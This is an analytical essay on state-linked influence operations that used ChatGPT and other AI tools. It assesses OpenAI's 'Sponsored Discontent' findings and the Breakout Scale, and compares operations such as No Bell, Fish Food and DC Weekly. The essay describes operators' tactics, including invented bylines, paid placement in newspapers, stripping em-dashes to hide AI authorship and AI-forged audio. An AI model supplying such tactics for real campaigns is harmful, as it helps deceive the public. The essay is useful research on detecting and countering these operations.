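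OpenAI made several versions of its claim that the operation was a first, and some hold up better than others. The broadest was that it had not previously seen "a likely Chinese influence actor successfully publishing articles in mainstream outlets in Latin America". This is true only if "influence actor" excludes Xinhua and China Daily. A narrower version specified a China-origin influence operation that had planted long articles in Latin American media to criticise the United States. None of the earlier cases combines all of those features, so the narrower claim stands. It is still a modest claim, because Chinese firms had already placed articles covertly and had already targeted Latin America, and this operation did both at once in established newspapers.

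OpenAI also said only that it knew of no earlier case. Paid articles under ordinary bylines are hard for outsiders to detect, and OpenAI found these because the operators had used ChatGPT. A firm that hired a human translator in 2019 could have placed similar articles without anyone noticing.

### The Category 4 rating

OpenAI rated Sponsored Discontent as Category 4 on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before joining OpenAI, to compare operations when nobody can measure their effect on opinion. In Category 1, an operation's content stays within one community on one platform. In Category 2, it either appears on several platforms without catching on or spreads to new communities on just one. In Category 3, it spreads to new communities on several platforms. In Category 4, mainstream media have carried it, and in Category 5, celebrities or politicians have amplified it.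 Category 6 covers operations that provoke a policy response or some other concrete action, or that call for violence.

OpenAI's rating is defensible under the literal wording of the scale, because established newspapers did run the articles. But the word "breakout" implies that people outside the operation chose to pass its content on. A newspaper's sales department can accept a sponsored article because the customer can pay, without any editor deciding that it is worth readers' time. If an operation can buy a rating of 4, the scale is a poor guide to how persuasive the operation was.

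The operators in the Iranian case in the same report also had ChatGPT write articles, a few of them in Spanish, but published them on websites that researchers had already linked to Iranian operations. OpenAI placed that activity at the low end of Category 2. Sponsored Discontent scored two categories higher, mainly because its articles ran on other people's websites, and someone had paid to place at least one of them.

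OpenAI justified the rating of 4 by "the wide readership of the Latin American news websites", while acknowledging that it could not measure engagement with the articles. A newspaper's readership is only an upper limit on the readership of any one article, and sponsored pieces often appear where few people look. Even the upper limit is hard to establish. Media Ownership Monitor reported 11.7 million visits to Grupo La República's sites, about a sixth of the 72.3 million for Grupo El Comercio's, but those figures cover the whole group and date from the mid-2010s, since when reading habits have changed. By 2026 social media was the main source of news for 49 per cent of Peruvians under 35, according to the Reuters Institute. Many of them would see a newspaper article only if somebody shared it, and OpenAI reported no shares.

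The newspapers lent the articles some credibility. The same survey found that only 32 per cent of Peruvians trusted the news overall in 2026, but that most of the individual news brands it asked about were trusted by a majority. Readers may well take an article in a familiar newspaper more seriously than a post from an unknown account on X. The word "patrocinado" presumably reduces that advantage for readers who notice it.

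The rating of 4 is best taken as a description of where the articles appeared. Evidence of reach would include other outlets repeating the articles, politicians quoting them, or at least readers arguing about them. OpenAI reported none of this. It may have missed some, since its investigation started from ChatGPT use, and the publishers' traffic figures would be a better measure of reach.

None of the publishers appears to have released such figures or commented publicly on OpenAI's findings. Searches for six of the headlines bring up no copies of the articles. The newspapers may have removed the articles or changed the headlines, or the search engines may have missed them, as they do many old pages, especially sponsored ones. There is no sign that any outlet has added a correction or a sponsorship label since February 2025.

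## Later operations compared: what AI added and what distribution added

In May 2024, nine months before the Sponsored Discontent report, Ben Nimmo said that AI lets operators write more and translate better, but that they will struggle without a credible way to put the material in front of people, according to Michigan Public. The operation's tweets would run into this problem. If he is right, the success of AI-written text in other operations should also depend on who publishes it.

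Eight operations disclosed later allow a rough check. OpenAI reported seven of them, and Graphika reported the eighth, Falsos Amigos. OpenAI assigned the ratings on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6.

| Operation | Probable origin | Where its material appeared | Reported reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Bell | Russia | African news sites; fake news Pages on Facebook | 53 articles under one byline; about 3,000 followers for one Page, almost none for three others | Low 4 |
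| Trolling Stone | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably elsewhere | Regional news sites in Argentina; fake news Pages on Facebook | Some articles placed; single-digit reactions to typical Facebook posts | Low 4 |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran | About a dozen small and medium outlets; social media comments | Almost 100 articles; few likes, views or replies for the comments | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Russia | A front think tank in Latin America; fake recordings and documents online | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |
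| Falsos Amigos | China | Its own websites and accounts; Facebook ads | Almost no engagement | None |
| Data Center Bandwagon | China | Fake accounts on X | No sign of spread beyond the operation | None |
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Fake accounts on X | Little or no engagement for most posts | 1 |
| Fish Food | Russia | X and Telegram accounts, some with large followings | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one prompt | High 3 |

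### Articles that found a publisher

No Bell was the work of a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote about African politics. The user sometimes pasted Russian instructions and detailed edits from someone they called their manager. Most of the articles praised Russia or criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

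African news sites ran many of the articles under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in Norway's national research database or the university's library. The author's photograph matched an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg. An editor could have made the same checks in a few minutes, but South Africa's Sunday Independent published Godsin's work with the full biography.

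Trolling Stone had the narrower aim of defending Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Part of the work came from a user in Pakistan whom OpenAI tied to a for-hire operator. The team translated articles about the case from Russian into Argentinian Spanish, and a few ended up on Argentinian news sites, though OpenAI could not tell how. The team then used ChatGPT to write comments on its own articles, and a range of accounts posted these comments. It also left complaints about Rolling Stone Argentina's coverage of Rudnev under the magazine's posts about music, and someone replied "eh????" to one of the complaints.

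Users in both operations tried to hide their use of AI by removing em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In one No Bell article, removing them garbled the text, but a Ghanaian site published it anyway, so the article can't have been accepted because it was polished.

The closest parallel to Sponsored Discontent is an Iranian operation that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Bogus Bylines". According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran. The articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026, and one of the outlets that published them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew very little response.

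But CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the articles also often drew few comments or reactions, so the contrast between ignored posts and successful articles is weaker than it looks. Unlike a tweet's likes and views, an article's readership is known only to its publisher, and OpenAI gave no readership figures for the No Bell or Trolling Stone articles. Some of them may have had fewer readers than a moderately popular tweet.

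There is better evidence that Dark Clark reached an audience. Its Russian operators seem to have controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank whose Latin American employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Those employees wrote most of the center's material. The operators used ChatGPT for internal reports, fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. Of the eight operations, Dark Clark received the highest rating and relied most on human staff, though the rating probably reflects its forgeries more than its research.

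### Operations with only their own channels

Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* describes ten websites that posed as news outlets and used AI to summarise or translate reports from CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. An eleventh site was an empty template. The articles appeared in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese at the same time as CGTN's originals, which suggests that publication was automated.

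The operators did little to hide that the articles came from CGTN. Every article ended with a link to the CGTN original, and some images still had CGTN's logo on them. Graphika judged that the operators were very likely in China but could not identify them, although one site's security certificate listed a company that CGTN and its parent broadcaster had set up.

The network had 16 social media accounts. Its active Facebook Pages had between 3,000 and 6,000 followers and at least three Pages ran ads, yet most posts received almost no likes. One Page's early posts received up to 2,000 likes each, but a few weeks later each new post was getting exactly one, which Graphika took as a sign of artificial engagement. Paying for distribution was evidently not enough to attract much engagement. An ad can put a post from an unknown outlet in front of people, but it doesn't give them a reason to trust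 it, as a byline in an established newspaper might. Graphika did not report how much the operators spent, so the ads may have been too few to matter.

The two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) were more like the comments on Cai Xia. The operators of one, Data Center Bandwagon, probably worked on the social media team of a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X posted them with links to genuine news stories. Many Americans were already worried about their bills, but the posts still attracted no audience.

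The users behind Tech and Tariffs wrote like people in China's public security system, and one called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users asked for cartoons about American trade policy that showed Trump but never Xi Jinping. Accounts in the same network also falsely claimed on X that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

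OpenAI's business depends on data centres, so it has a reason to overstate foreign involvement in the debate over them. This makes its finding that the campaign's posts drew little attention more credible, because a larger audience would have made that involvement seem more important.

These cases fit Nimmo's argument, but they can't show the effect of distribution alone, because the operations that placed articles also wrote longer pieces, for different countries and about different subjects. A fairer comparison would keep the text as similar as possible and change only the account that posted it.

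### Seven tweets from one prompt

Fish Food comes closest to that. It involved ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-seen had 57 views, from an account with 827 followers.

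OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. The example shows that AI-written text can't attract an audience by itself, because the same model, user and prompt produced both the success and the failure.

Follower counts may not explain the whole gap. The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views. That tweet got about one view for every four followers, while the smaller account's got about one for every fifteen. Other users may have shared the larger account's tweet, X may have recommended it more often, or it may have been better written. Some of the followers or views could also be fake.

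This was not a controlled experiment, because the seven tweets had different wording and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. The operators may have given the best one to their biggest account. OpenAI counted followers on 26 January 2026, possibly well after the tweets went out, and gave exact figures for only the top and bottom of a group of six.

There was also no human-written tweet for comparison. AI wrote all six, so AI authorship can't explain the differences between them. Measuring its effect would require posting human and AI tweets at random from the same accounts. Fish Food is good evidence that the choice of account matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether a human writer would have done better or worse than ChatGPT.

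### What changed at DC Weekly

The best evidence that AI does help comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of DC Weekly. This Russia-linked site posed as an American news outlet and had invented journalists. Until 20 September 2023 it copied its articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. After that it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other outlets. The date is known because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one on keeping a cynical tone about NATO and the US government.

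Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles posted between April and November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the switch. The researchers chose those months for comparison because output had dropped in the last two months before the switch, which would have made the increase look larger.

The increase probably happened because the site had more material to choose from. Faster writing probably explains little of it, since copying an article takes almost no time. AI could translate Russian state media into English and give a mainstream report the slant the operators wanted. The operators also had it score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

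The topics changed too. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the text into 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each article's mix, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the article belonging to each topic. An article about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as the mix becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures how many topics a typical article combines, so it is a slightly odd guide to how many the whole site covers. In a separate test, they found much more about guns and crime after the switch, even allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

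The researchers then showed articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, to a sample of American adults and analysed 880 responses. Readers of both sets agreed more with the articles' main claims than people who had not read them. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. So AI let the operators publish far more without an obvious loss of persuasiveness. The comparison was fairly demanding, because people had written the copied articles for real political outlets.

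The survey did not test whether a propagandist could find readers, though, because its readers were recruited for the study. Wack and colleagues also could not rule out that something else changed at the site in September 2023, such as its staff or budget.

DC Weekly's best-known success was an invented story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The operators crafted such stories carefully and used the mass of rewritten news mainly to make the site look real. AI therefore probably helped distribution indirectly, by making a fake outlet more believable. The Iranian operators used AI for distribution more directly when they had ChatGPT prepare their pitches to editors. Nimmo's distinction between content and distribution is useful, but AI can contribute to both.

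### More output, uncertain influence

In Sponsored Discontent, AI probably helped most with translation, since the operators apparently knew little Spanish. They could have hired a translator, but that would have cost more, and the translator might have asked questions about the work. Nobody has published figures for how much any of these operations saved by using AI.

Newer research mostly agrees that AI increases output. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models will write content for state-backed operations, assumes they can produce persuasive posts in dozens of languages at little cost. It also cites experiments in which AI-written text changed people's attitudes. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared data from 2016 and 2024 and found a shift from repeating messages in bulk to more varied and targeted ones. The shift is consistent with operators adopting AI, but the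 study does not claim that AI caused it, and much else changed in those eight years.

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviews well-known operations that use AI and finds that they have become faster and larger, while their content has stayed poor and few real people have engaged with it. But two of its examples suggest that some operations reached many people. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with AI-generated voices, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. The paper discounts the views because the videos had few genuine comments, but plenty of people watch videos without commenting, so the audience was large unless most of the views were fake. The paper also quotes the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, which found that the Russian operation CopyCop had achieved very high visibility.

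Whether any of this changes public opinion is a harder question, and DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still treats it as open.

The sample of known operations is also skewed. OpenAI can report only operations that used its models and that it caught. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it publishes the most notable and novel cases it finds, rather than typical ones. That probably makes the average operation look more successful than it is. But the most careful operators may be missing from the sample. The police-linked user behind the "cyber special operations" reports described teams that ran Chinese models locally. A team that wrote its articles with local models, paid newspapers to run them and used no fake accounts might not appear in any company's report.
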